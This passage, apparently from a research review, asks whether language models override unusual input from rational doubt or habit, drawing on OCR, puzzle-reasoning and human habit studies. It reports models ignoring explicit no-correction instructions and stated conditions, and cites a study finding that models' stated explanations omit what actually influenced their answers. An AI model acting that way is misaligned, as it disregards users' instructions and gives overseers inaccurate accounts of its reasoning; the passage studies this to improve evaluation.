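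The experimenter can also change the odds without telling the model that the spelling is deliberate, by using "prios" twice in the sentence. If each typo has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and typos are independent, making the same one twice has a chance of 1 in a million. The odds of a typo again fall from 100:1 to 1:10. Real typos are not fully independent, since a bad speller repeats the same mistake, so the odds would actually fall less. But a model that still corrects a word after five identical uses and a glossary entry has very little reason to suspect a typo.

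The experiments below did not ask the models whether they believed what they had been told, which limits what any remaining errors can prove.

### Altered words in page images

The most detailed test of a no-correction instruction is in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, which gives vision-language models images of text from a benchmark called FaithC4. The benchmark has 1,455 single-page documents made from web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers altered words until about 5% of the characters on each page had changed, then rendered the page as a clean, legible image.

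They altered the words in three ways. Scrambling rearranges the letters inside a word, so "standard" might become "sdanartd". Visual substitution uses lookalike letters and gives "stsndord". Random substitution replaces every letter and gives something like "xkpmewqi". The Chinese pages have no scrambled version, because Chinese is written without spaces between words.

The test covered eight general-purpose models, five models specialised in reading documents and two traditional text-recognition programs. The general-purpose models received a plain request to extract all the text. The main measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words on the page.

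On English pages, the alterations raised the error rate of the traditional programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. These programs have almost no expectations about which words are likely. The error rate of InternVL3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, rose by as much as 6.9 points. But the error rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also a general-purpose model, rose by at most 0.23 points.

Many of these errors were ordinary misreadings, so the researchers also sorted the errors on scrambled words by type. For Qwen3.5-4B, 27% of these errors restored the original word, though the paper's discussion mistakenly describes the figure as a share of all altered words. Multiplying this share by the model's error rate on scrambled words, which the paper reports for each system, gives a rough rate of restoration.

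| System | Scrambled words copied wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

Restoration was therefore rare, even without any instruction against it. These models don't correct scrambled words by default, though even rare corrections are a problem for an archive that needs exact transcripts.

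For two models, the researchers then added a warning that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random strings, and an instruction not to correct them. This tests whether the model keeps correcting when the user clearly doesn't want corrections. It doesn't test whether the model doubts the text, because the warning already allows for typos. The table gives word error rates on English pages, in percentage points. "Added" is the increase over unaltered pages, and "total" also includes the errors the model made on unaltered pages.

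| Model and alteration | Added, plain prompt | Added, no-correction prompt | Total, plain prompt | Total, no-correction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambled | 2.04 | 1.07 | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, visual | 2.05 | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, random | 1.69 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, scrambled | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, visual | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.88 | 1.44 |
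| Qwen3.5-4B, random | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The instruction cut the added errors by roughly 30% to 50%. It also raised the error rate on unaltered pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B. Part of that reduction comes from measuring against this higher baseline, and total errors fell by only 10% to 26%.

The fall in word error rate doesn't show that the instruction prevented up to half of the restorations, because the rate covers the whole page and altered words also cause mistakes in the words around them. On scrambled pages, about 90% of the words that Qwen3-VL-4B got wrong were unaltered. The restored words contribute only about 0.09 percentage points to its error rate, so they can't account for most of a 0.97-point fall. The added errors from random strings also fell by about a third, although a random string gives the model no obvious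 word to restore.

The main experiment and the prompt comparison also have different starting points. For the same model and alteration, the increase is 3.31 points in the main results and 2.04 in the comparison, so it is unwise to combine their figures except roughly. The gap between 0.09 and 0.97 is too wide for this difference to matter. To make the comparison test correction, the researchers would need to sort the errors under the new prompt as well and count the restored words.

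Switching on step-by-step reasoning made little difference. But Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B left its reasoning section empty, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

### What the probe of one model adds

In a separate experiment, the researchers highlighted one word on each English page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases, 6.0% of the visual ones and none of the random ones. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

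Rational discounting predicts this pattern, because a scrambled short word often looks like a typo, while "xkpmewqi" is not a plausible typo for "standard". Habit predicts it too, because a slightly scrambled word still resembles the familiar one and can lead the model to produce it. The difference between the kinds of alteration therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each part of its input at a given stage, or layer, of its computation. Scrambled words received 2.14 times as much attention as the originals in one early layer and 1.93 times as much in one late layer, though some layers in between gave them less. The paper concludes that the model detects the altered word but fails to act on it.

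That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The averages include all 409 scrambled words, of which the model restored only 20. Of those 20, 19 were in the quarter of words whose scrambling had changed the model's final internal representation the least, or about 19% of that quarter. (The paper gives 4.66%, which is the share of all 409 words.) Attention was slightly lower in this quarter than in the others. So the model may have restored these words partly because it barely detected the difference between, for example, "prbolem" and "problem".

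Images also create doubt about which letters are on the page, and assuring the model that the writer meant the odd spelling can't remove it. Qwen3-VL-4B read 96% of the unaltered words correctly but copied only 69% of the scrambled ones exactly, and came within two letters of the altered spelling on another 21%. A reader who can't make out every letter has a good reason to rely on what words usually look like. Testing the assurance on typed text mostly avoids this problem.

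The problem is worse with real documents. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested text-recognition systems on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They told the models that accepted free-form prompts to preserve the original spelling. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with reasoning on, still corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left the misspelling "permamentes" unchanged.

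These examples show that models can still make corrections in ordinary archive work despite an explicit instruction against them. They don't show how many corrections the instruction prevented, because Gardella and colleagues didn't run the models without it. The scans are noisy black-and-white copies of microfilm, so the models may also have been unsure which letters were on the page.

### Famous problems with changed conditions

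With maths problems and puzzles, models sometimes state their doubts. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but need a different solution. It consists of 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 50 from the benchmark MATH500 and 80 puzzles on ten themes. In one puzzle, an attendant has to make room for a new car in an infinite garage that is only partly full. The answer is to use an empty space, but the puzzle resembles a famous one about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where every guest has to move.

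Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the models' written reasoning. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting a clear condition. In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of what the prompt states. The third pattern, "input distrust", is the most relevant here. The model treats a stated condition as a typo, a translation mistake or some other error, and sets it aside. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

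An assurance test should only count runs in which the model registered the changed condition, and Jang and colleagues tried to design their score to do this. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution, and passed the run if it judged that the response reflected the conditions. The score is the share of passing runs that gave the correct answer. If 80 of 100 runs pass and 24 of those 80 are correct, the score is 30%.

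The table compares models without long reasoning to related models with it, using this score in per cent.

| Without long reasoning → with it | Modified AIME | Modified MATH500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59 → 49 | 56 → 48 | 41 → 39 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
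| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 38 → 37 | 43 → 50 | 64 → 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 38 → 31 | 43 → 39 | 64 → 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

The reasoning model scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the OpenAI models are not two versions of the same system, but the drops for the Qwen3 models on the puzzles are too large to dismiss. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current ones behave.

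The score is also a weaker check on understanding than it appears, because the judge's instructions are to accept a response if any part of it resembles any step of the correct solution. A model could write such a part without understanding the changed condition. The score may be biased between the two kinds of model, too. A short response can fit entirely within 15 paragraphs, so the judge may see a finished solution from a model without long reasoning but only the opening of a reasoning model's response. Selecting finished responses that resemble the correct solution would favour correct ones.

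Plain accuracy counts every run, so it avoids that bias. By this measure, Qwen3-32B still did better on the modified AIME problems with reasoning switched off (43%) than with it on (30%). But the first comparison reverses on the puzzles, where QwQ-32B got 38% right and Qwen2.5-32B got 30%.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) supports the general finding with a different set of simplified puzzles. Models that could solve the famous originals tended to fail the easy versions, even when they could solve differently described problems that needed the same logic. Those problems serve as a positive control, since solving them shows that the logic alone wasn't too hard. The failures had something to do with the resemblance to the famous puzzle, but that resemblance could have either triggered a habit or suggested to the model that the user had misquoted the original.

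### The hints that denied typos

To reduce input distrust, Jang and colleagues added hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as given. They tried three versions based on the three patterns, using the maths problems. The table gives the score among runs that passed the judge, with the printed margins.

| Condition | Modified AIME | Modified MATH500 | Original AIME | Original MATH500 |
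|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 33.3 ± 6.6 | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 75.4 ± 6.9 | 88.0 ± 4.7 |
| Hint 1 | 45.3 ± 8.1 | 46.9 ± 6.5 | 81.4 ± 6.6 | 88.8 ± 4.2 |
| Hint 2 | 38.2 ± 7.4 | 42.1 ± 6.4 | 76.3 ± 6.2 | 88.5 ± 4.6 |
| Hint 3 | 41.2 ± 7.5 | 37.8 ± 6.0 | 74.2 ± 6.8 | 90.1 ± 4.2 |

The paper's description could mean that all three hints denied typos. If only one did, and the hints are numbered in the order the paper lists the patterns, it was Hint 2. The gain from denying typos would then be about 5 points on AIME, the smallest of the three hints, and about 7.5 on MATH500. But this matching of hints to patterns is a guess, so 38% is not an established result of denying typos.

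Even the largest gain on AIME, 12 points with Hint 1, is uncertain because the set has only 34 problems. The printed margins are about one standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If the scores with and without the hint were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 10 points, and a 95% interval would run from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 32. Comparing the two results problem by problem would probably narrow this range. Every hint raised the score on both modified sets, so some benefit is likely, but its size is unclear.

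The remaining errors at first seem to be strong evidence against rational discounting. Even with the best hint, the model got more than half of the modified problems wrong in runs that passed the judge, compared with only about a fifth of the original AIME problems. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on familiar patterns despite the assurance.

But some of the remaining errors are probably in the answer key. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each original problem, 1,100 in all. OpenAI's o4-mini filtered them and a person with mathematical training reviewed the results, which left 84. The paper prints six of these as examples, and three of the six are faulty:

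- One asks for every real x that makes (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) equal to 2. The key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ (ghi), where the letters stand for the digits 1 to 9 and the first six digits are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84.
- One asks for the least value of a + b when b has to be greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

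A model that solved the first two correctly would be marked wrong. On the third, a model that treated the problem as containing an error would be right, and a hint denying any error would be misleading. Six examples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 are faulty, but they mean that not every wrong answer can be treated as stubbornness. They also give a model reason to discount the hint on at least some problems.

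Jang and colleagues describe adding the hints to the model's response. If the hints appeared there and not in the user's message, the model may not have treated them as coming from the person who wrote the problem.

A better version would use puzzles with short, checkable answers and put the assurance in the user's message. ReasoningTrap has suitable ones, such as measuring 3 gallons of water with jugs that include a 3-gallon one. The experimenter would leave out self-contradictory puzzles, such as one where the solver must find the heavier coin among 12 identical coins. The model would also rate how likely the user is to have misquoted the famous version of each remaining puzzle.

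### Whether a stated doubt causes the answer

When a model writes "this is probably a typo" and then solves the familiar problem, doubt about the condition may have led it to the familiar answer. Or the model might have given that answer anyway, and written the doubt only to justify it. Telling the model that the odd text is deliberate would stop the error in the first case but might only change the justification in the second.

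Some evidence suggests that a reasoning model's answer isn't always settled at the start. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer immediately. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, its score on the modified AIME problems rose from 33% to 54%, a larger gain than any hint produced, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%. The experiment suggests that the later reasoning contributed to some of the errors on modified problems, though it doesn't show that doubts about typos were the harmful part.

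Other evidence fits the idea of an excuse. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 visual puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. They then examined all 293 failed attempts from one round by three open models whose full reasoning was available (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B). Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 50.

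Each failure came from a decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the attempts, the belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution or most of it and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of those, it went back to its first, wrong belief. For example, one model calculated where a falling block would land, stated this as its conclusion and then submitted the position it had chosen first.

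The models often defended the wrong belief with invented support. In 74% of the failed attempts they reported details that weren't on the screen, and in 66% they relied on assumptions about how such puzzles usually work. They relied on these assumptions in 89% of the 36 attempts that rejected a correct solution, and in 16% of the 31 attempts that never questioned the first belief. Assuming that a puzzle works the usual way resembles assuming that odd text is a typo for the usual version, because in both cases the model replaces what is in front of it with what it expects.

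This is suggestive, but the sample of 293 attempts contains only failures. It leaves out any attempt in which a model corrected its first belief and solved the puzzle, so we can't tell from the figures how often reasoning fixes a mistake. It does for some models. Raising the reasoning effort took Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 29.6% to 74.4% on the same puzzles. Longer reasoning also gives a labeller more text in which to find an invented detail. Most of the wrong beliefs were about what was on a screen, whereas a model has the full text of a typed prompt.

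A model can also write down the right evidence without using it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), one model received a wrong answer from another on questions it could answer correctly alone. Two annotators read 60 chains of reasoning in which the study's two stronger models had adopted the wrong answer. They agreed almost perfectly that the models had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the other model anyway. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. On one set of questions, two of four models improved slightly and two got worse, but no change was statistically significant.

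Correctly restating a changed condition shows that the model read it, which is useful as a positive control, but not that the condition influenced the answer. A doubt the model writes down could also have no effect on the answer.

We can find out by changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this by inserting a false reason into a model's reasoning section, telling it to leave out something that a normal answer would include. In one example, the model was to avoid mentioning Einstein, either because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name or, in an extreme version, out of hatred for humans. The researchers then tested whether the model would admit the influence. The overall finding, given in the title, is that the inserted text affected the answers but the models didn't acknowledge it.

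That result is evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. It also means that a model's explanation of its answer is a poor guide to the real reason, so asking "Did you correct this because you thought it was a typo?" wouldn't settle the question.

For the copying task, the experimenter could collect runs in which a reasoning model writes "'prios' is probably a typo" and then corrects the word. They would cut each run off just after that sentence, replace the sentence with "'prios' is probably deliberate", and let the model continue. A second group would get a neutral replacement that also names the odd word, such as "'prios' has five letters", to check whether any interruption changes the result.

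Suppose the model corrects the word in 90 of 100 untouched runs, 88 of 100 with the neutral replacement, and 15 of 100 with the reversed one. The model's stated view of the word then strongly affects its answer. If it still corrects the word in 85 runs with the reversed sentence, the stated doubt has little effect. The experimenter should also read the rest of the reasoning, since the model might reject the inserted sentence and return to its first view, as models often did in Ding and colleagues' study.

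Even if the model's doubt causes its answer, the doubt may be unreasonable. A familiar phrase could trigger the sentence "this is probably a typo" as automatically as it triggers a familiar word, and the answer would then follow from that sentence. An experimenter could test for this by varying the evidence and counting how often the model writes the doubt. A rational reader should express it often when a careless typist writes "prios" once, seldom when a careful typist writes it five times, and hardly ever after a credible assurance that the spelling is deliberate. If the model writes it equally often in all three cases, the doubt is itself part of the habit.

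## Changing the consequences to test for habit

If "prios" is very probably a typo and a wrong correction does no harm, a sensible reader would change it to "priors" in all of 100 copies, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily showing a habit. A low error rate doesn't rule out habit either, since the habit might cover only a few very familiar words. A habit continues even when nobody wants its outcome any more, so the experimenter has to change the outcome and see whether the response changes too.

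*AgentHabit* (2026) uses "habit" more loosely, to describe tendencies that recur across an AI agent's tasks. Such a tendency can be fully goal-directed. For example, an agent that always double-checks its work may do so because checking helps, and might stop if checking no longer helped.

### When a correction is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that "prios" is a typo, and assume for now that the user wants typos corrected. Let B be the benefit of a right correction and C the cost of a wrong one. Copying the word as typed counts as zero. Then:

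expected gain from correcting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Correcting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so a rational corrector follows this rule:

correct only if p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B and C are both 1, the threshold is 50%. If C rises to 20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. So in the earlier example, a model that is 90% sure of a typo should correct it when C is 1 and copy it when C is 20, while a model acting out of habit would correct it in both cases.

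Under the same rule, stated in odds, the model should make the correction only if the odds of a typo exceed C ÷ B. With the earlier odds of 100 to 1, raising C from 1 to 20 shouldn't change anything, because 100 is greater than 20. An experimenter who found no change might report a habit when the model had acted as it should under the rule. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter can ask the model for its estimate of p in a separate conversation, then pick values of C above and below the point where the right choice changes.

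The benefit may also be larger than the experimenter assumes, for instance if training heavily rewarded tidy spelling. With B at 10 and C at 20, the threshold is only 67%, so a model that is 90% sure should keep correcting. At a cost of 1,000, though, the threshold is 99% even with the larger benefit. If the model keeps correcting at every cost from 1 to 1,000, an unusual B is unlikely to be the reason.

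Outside a forced choice, the model has another option. It can copy "prios" and add a note saying that the word may be a typo. Suppose the note costs the user 0.2 in time and attention, and lets the user fix a real typo and get the full benefit. The expected gain is then p × B − 0.2. It doesn't depend on C, because a note changes nothing in the text. With p at 90% and B at 1, the gains are:

| Cost of a wrong correction | Correct | Copy and flag | Copy silently |
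|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

A rational model that could flag the odd word would switch from correcting it to flagging it as wrong corrections became more harmful. A flagged copy shows that the model noticed the word. But a note in the middle of a file can break the program that reads the file, which makes flagging a much worse option. The experimenter should allow notes in every condition or in none, and count flagged copies separately from unflagged ones.

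### A two-by-two design

The stakes test becomes more informative when it also varies the evidence for a typo, as the test with careful and careless typists did. Every prompt contains the same sentence and the same instruction to correct the typist's slips and keep every word the typist meant. A right correction earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses either 1 point or 20.

Under the earlier priors, a typist who turns "priors" into "prios" once in 10,000 times makes the odds of a slip 10 to 1. A typist who does so once in a million times makes them 1 to 10. Four kinds of model would then behave as follows:

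| Model | Careless typist, cost 1 | Careless typist, cost 20 | Careful typist, cost 1 | Careful typist, cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs doubt and cost | Corrects | Copies | Copies | Copies |
| Weighs doubt only | Corrects | Corrects | Copies | Copies |
| Weighs cost only | Corrects | Copies | Corrects | Copies |
| Habit | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |

If the test used only the careless typist, a model that weighs doubt but ignores consequences would look the same as one acting from habit. The first model's corrections still depend on the evidence, so a familiar cue isn't simply triggering a familiar word. An engineer could repair that model by setting a higher threshold for corrections, but this wouldn't help with a response that ignores the evidence as well.

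Testing more levels of each factor allows a stricter check. The model should switch from correcting to copying where the odds of a slip equal C ÷ B. If those odds rise tenfold and B stays the same, the model should keep correcting until C is ten times as large. There is no reason to expect this proportional shift from a model that merely becomes more cautious when it reads a large number.

This test points to habit if changing the consequences doesn't change the model's behavior, but a small experiment can easily miss a real change. Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 sentences when the consequences are minor and 76 of 100 when they are serious. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or a fall of 15 points. With 1,000 sentences at each level, the standard error drops to about 2 points. The sentences should all be different, because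 repeating one sentence only gives a more precise result for that sentence.

### Checking that the model could have passed

A model may ignore the consequences because it has misunderstood them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more generally that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Its framework therefore runs standard capability tests before changing the agent's surroundings and goals.

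The copying task needs several positive controls. In separate conversations, the model should be able to describe what the instruction requires and the consequence of changing a word the typist meant. It should also be able to write "prios" when nothing in the prompt suggests "priors".

A model may be able to state the cost of an error without being able to use it in a decision. The experimenter can check this by offering a bet that wins 1 point with a 90% chance and loses 20 with a 10% chance. This is the same choice as the high-cost correction, but without the familiar word. If the model accepts the bet, it is bad at weighing stakes in general, and its corrections are weak evidence of habit. If it refuses the bet but still makes the correction, the familiar word is probably the cause.

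These checks have to cover individual items as well as the average. In an experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, 107 people pressed keys for two outcomes that were each worth money, and then one outcome was changed to cost money. People who had trained for three days showed no detectable increase in habit over those who had trained for one. On average, people clearly liked the costly outcome less. But the 36 who adjusted their pressing only a little rated it, as a group, as more pleasant than the other 71 did. Some of them probably looked habitual only because they had missed or misread the instructions.

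A language model can also understand the consequences for one sentence and misread them for another. The experimenter should therefore ask the model about the consequences for each sentence and set aside the sentences where its answer is wrong.

Another useful control is to scramble the warning about the consequences so that it contains the same words but no usable information. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) used this kind of manipulation on the facts that should decide an agent's action. It reports that final actions followed those facts, and failed when the researchers removed the facts, scrambled them, or replaced them with a prior for some action. In a stakes test, a model that copies "prios" just as often after the scrambled warning as after the real one isn't responding to the consequences.

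### Keeping the stakes apart from the user's wishes

Points are artificial, so an experimenter may prefer a realistic consequence, such as "This is a legal exhibit, and any changed word will make it inadmissible." But this sentence also reveals what the user wants, because a lawyer copying an exhibit wants every character kept, including the typos.

Mentioning the exhibit could change the answer just by making it less likely that the user wants typos corrected. Suppose it lowers that chance from 95% to 5%, while the chance of a typo stays at 95%. The chance that "priors" is the right output then falls from about 90% to about 5%. A rational model would copy the word as written even if the penalty for a wrong correction were only 1. The experiment would therefore repeat the clearer-wording test rather than show whether the model responds to stakes.

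If the model copies "prios" after reading about the legal exhibit, the reason could be the consequences of an error or the user's wishes, so the exhibit is a poor way to show that a model weighs consequences. It is a reasonable way to look for habit, because a model that still writes "priors" has ignored both. That is stronger evidence of habit than ignoring the consequences alone, provided that the model passes the positive controls.

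To isolate the harm from wrong corrections, the experimenter can keep the document and the user's wishes fixed and vary what happens to mistakes. Suppose a court wants a transcript with the typist's slips corrected and the witness's own words kept. In the low-stakes version, a clerk checks every changed word against the recording and restores any word the witness really said. In the high-stakes version, the transcript goes straight to the judge. Because the clerk looks only at changed words, a slip the model leaves in does the same damage either way, so B stays the same and only C changes.

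Mentioning a missing safety check may still hint that the user wants extra care. So the experimenter should also ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely the word is to be a slip and whether the court wants slips corrected. If both answers stay the same while the model makes fewer corrections, the change in consequences is the best explanation. Another version could give an equally stern warning about something irrelevant, such as the page numbers. If that warning lowers the correction rate just as much, the model is responding to the tone.

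### What devaluation has shown in people

Researchers have adapted the rat experiments for people by telling participants that an outcome has lost its value or by visibly removing it. In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011) compared 21 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder with 30 healthy people. Patients with this disorder repeat actions that they often describe as senseless. Everyone learned by trial and error which response to each cue earned points, and then the researchers made some outcomes worthless. The patients kept responding for the worthless outcomes more often than the healthy people did.

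In a later experiment, participants could avoid electric shocks by responding to a warning cue. The researchers then took the electrodes off one wrist. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) reports that before the long training, the patients had controlled their responses well. After it, they responded more than the healthy group to the cue for the disconnected shock, but no more to the cue for the live one.

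These results look like strong habits, but weak goal-directed control could also produce them. In the points experiment, the patients knew the right response to each cue but knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who doesn't know which outcome an action earns has no reason to stop when that outcome loses its value. The patients also did poorly when choosing between two gambles, where they had no earlier response to repeat, so habit can't explain all their difficulties.

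If repetition builds habits, longer training should make people less sensitive to a loss of value. In five experiments, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce that effect in healthy people:

| Outcome that lost its value | People | Training trials per cue |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 |
| Loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 |
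| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 and 160, for different cues |
| Snacks | 64 | 12 or 72 |
| Snacks | 51 | 16 or 96 |

None of the experiments found that more training led to stronger habits. In the shock experiment, responses to the disconnected shock fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the live one, and the amount of training made no clear difference. In the last snack experiment, the long-training group averaged 11,407 presses and the short-training group 2,105, yet both cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar degree.

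The two snack experiments were attempts to repeat the only earlier study in which long training had produced habits in people. Null results are weak evidence that an effect doesn't exist, and many people did keep responding somewhat for unwanted snacks. But if results on these tasks don't depend on the amount of training, a patient's failure on them probably isn't a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues therefore favour weak goal-directed control as the explanation for the patients' behaviour. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* also supports this explanation, because it links patients' excessive responding to unusual activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain region that earlier work associates with goal-directed control.

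Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the task into a mobile game and found that longer training did reduce sensitivity to a loss of value. But the most engaged players, who got the most training and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but had to exclude 30% to 50% of its participants.

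Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the habitual response when forced to answer quickly, and the goal-directed one when they had longer to prepare. A habit can therefore exist without showing when people have time to prepare. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to run the stakes test with reasoning off and then on. If the model takes the stakes into account only with reasoning on, the familiar word is a default that reasoning can override.

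People may keep doing something even when they know it no longer works. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) weakened the link between an action and its result instead of making the result worthless. According to the review *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, patients reported that their actions now had less effect, but had trouble adjusting them. A language model would fit this pattern if it correctly stated the harm a wrong correction would do and then made the correction anyway.

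### Habits that come from repetition alone

In the account that Carvalho and colleagues set out, a habit relies on a stored value that past rewards built up and that changes slowly. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, model habits without one. In their model, taking an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to take it there again. In a chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace this idea to early psychologists such as William James and note that, on this view, it doesn't matter whether the action brought a reward.

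Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, use a formula of this kind. Habit strength runs from 0 to 1, and each time the cue appears and the person performs the action, it changes as follows:

new strength = old strength − decay × old strength + gain × (1 − old strength)

If the person doesn't perform the action, the last term is zero. With a decay of 0.05 and a gain of 0.2, a habit strength of 0.5 rises to 0.575 after one repetition and falls to 0.475 after a missed one. With constant repetition, it levels off at 0.8. The formula has no term for reward, so making the outcome worthless doesn't affect habit strength until the person stops performing the action.

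The same paper gives an example of the result. At a press conference early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, told people to stop shaking hands. He then welcomed a medical expert on stage and shook his hand. If asked, Rutte could have stated the instruction and the reason for it, so he would have passed the positive controls.

Psychologists still disagree about which account is right. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that reward-driven learning can't explain habits, because habits are defined by not depending on outcomes. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found modelling evidence that people's habits came only from repetition, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* found that repetition weakened goal-directed control. *Hierarchical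 Action Control* supports the other side, citing rats that had learned sequences of actions. The rats' single actions didn't change when a food lost its value, but they performed the whole sequence less when it led to that food. A response can therefore look habitual when single actions are measured, even if the sequence they belong to is goal-directed.

The repetition account fits next-token prediction better than the stored-value account. When a model trains on "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", the update makes "fonder" more likely after the preceding words, regardless of whether that ending led to a good outcome. A memorised ending could therefore be a habit in the repetition sense without any history of reward. But this is an analogy between two learning rules, and it doesn't show that a model would still give the memorised ending when told that doing so has a bad consequence.

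Priors and habits are also less distinct than they sound. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated robot whose habitual actions come from a prior over its intentions. Its goal-directed actions come from the same distribution, updated to take a goal into account. By that definition, acting from habit means acting on the prior as if nobody had supplied a goal. Using a prior is rational as long as the instruction and the stakes can still change the result.

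### A devaluation protocol for language-model agents

The most complete plan for testing habit in a machine comes from psychiatry. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) ask what would show that a machine's behavior comes from the same process as a patient's. One of their worked examples is an agent that keeps acting to obtain outcomes that have lost their value. Their protocol for this case is designed to distinguish weak goal-directed control from excess habit.

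The experimenter first uses rewards to train two identical copies of the agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one copy briefly and the other for longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the final test, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld the pellets.

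If the agent keeps responding, three comparisons help to explain why. The experimenter compares the two lengths of training and tests whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. The last step is to silence the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response, and see whether the agent starts to respect the loss of value. The two explanations predict different results:

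| Explanation | Brief or extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
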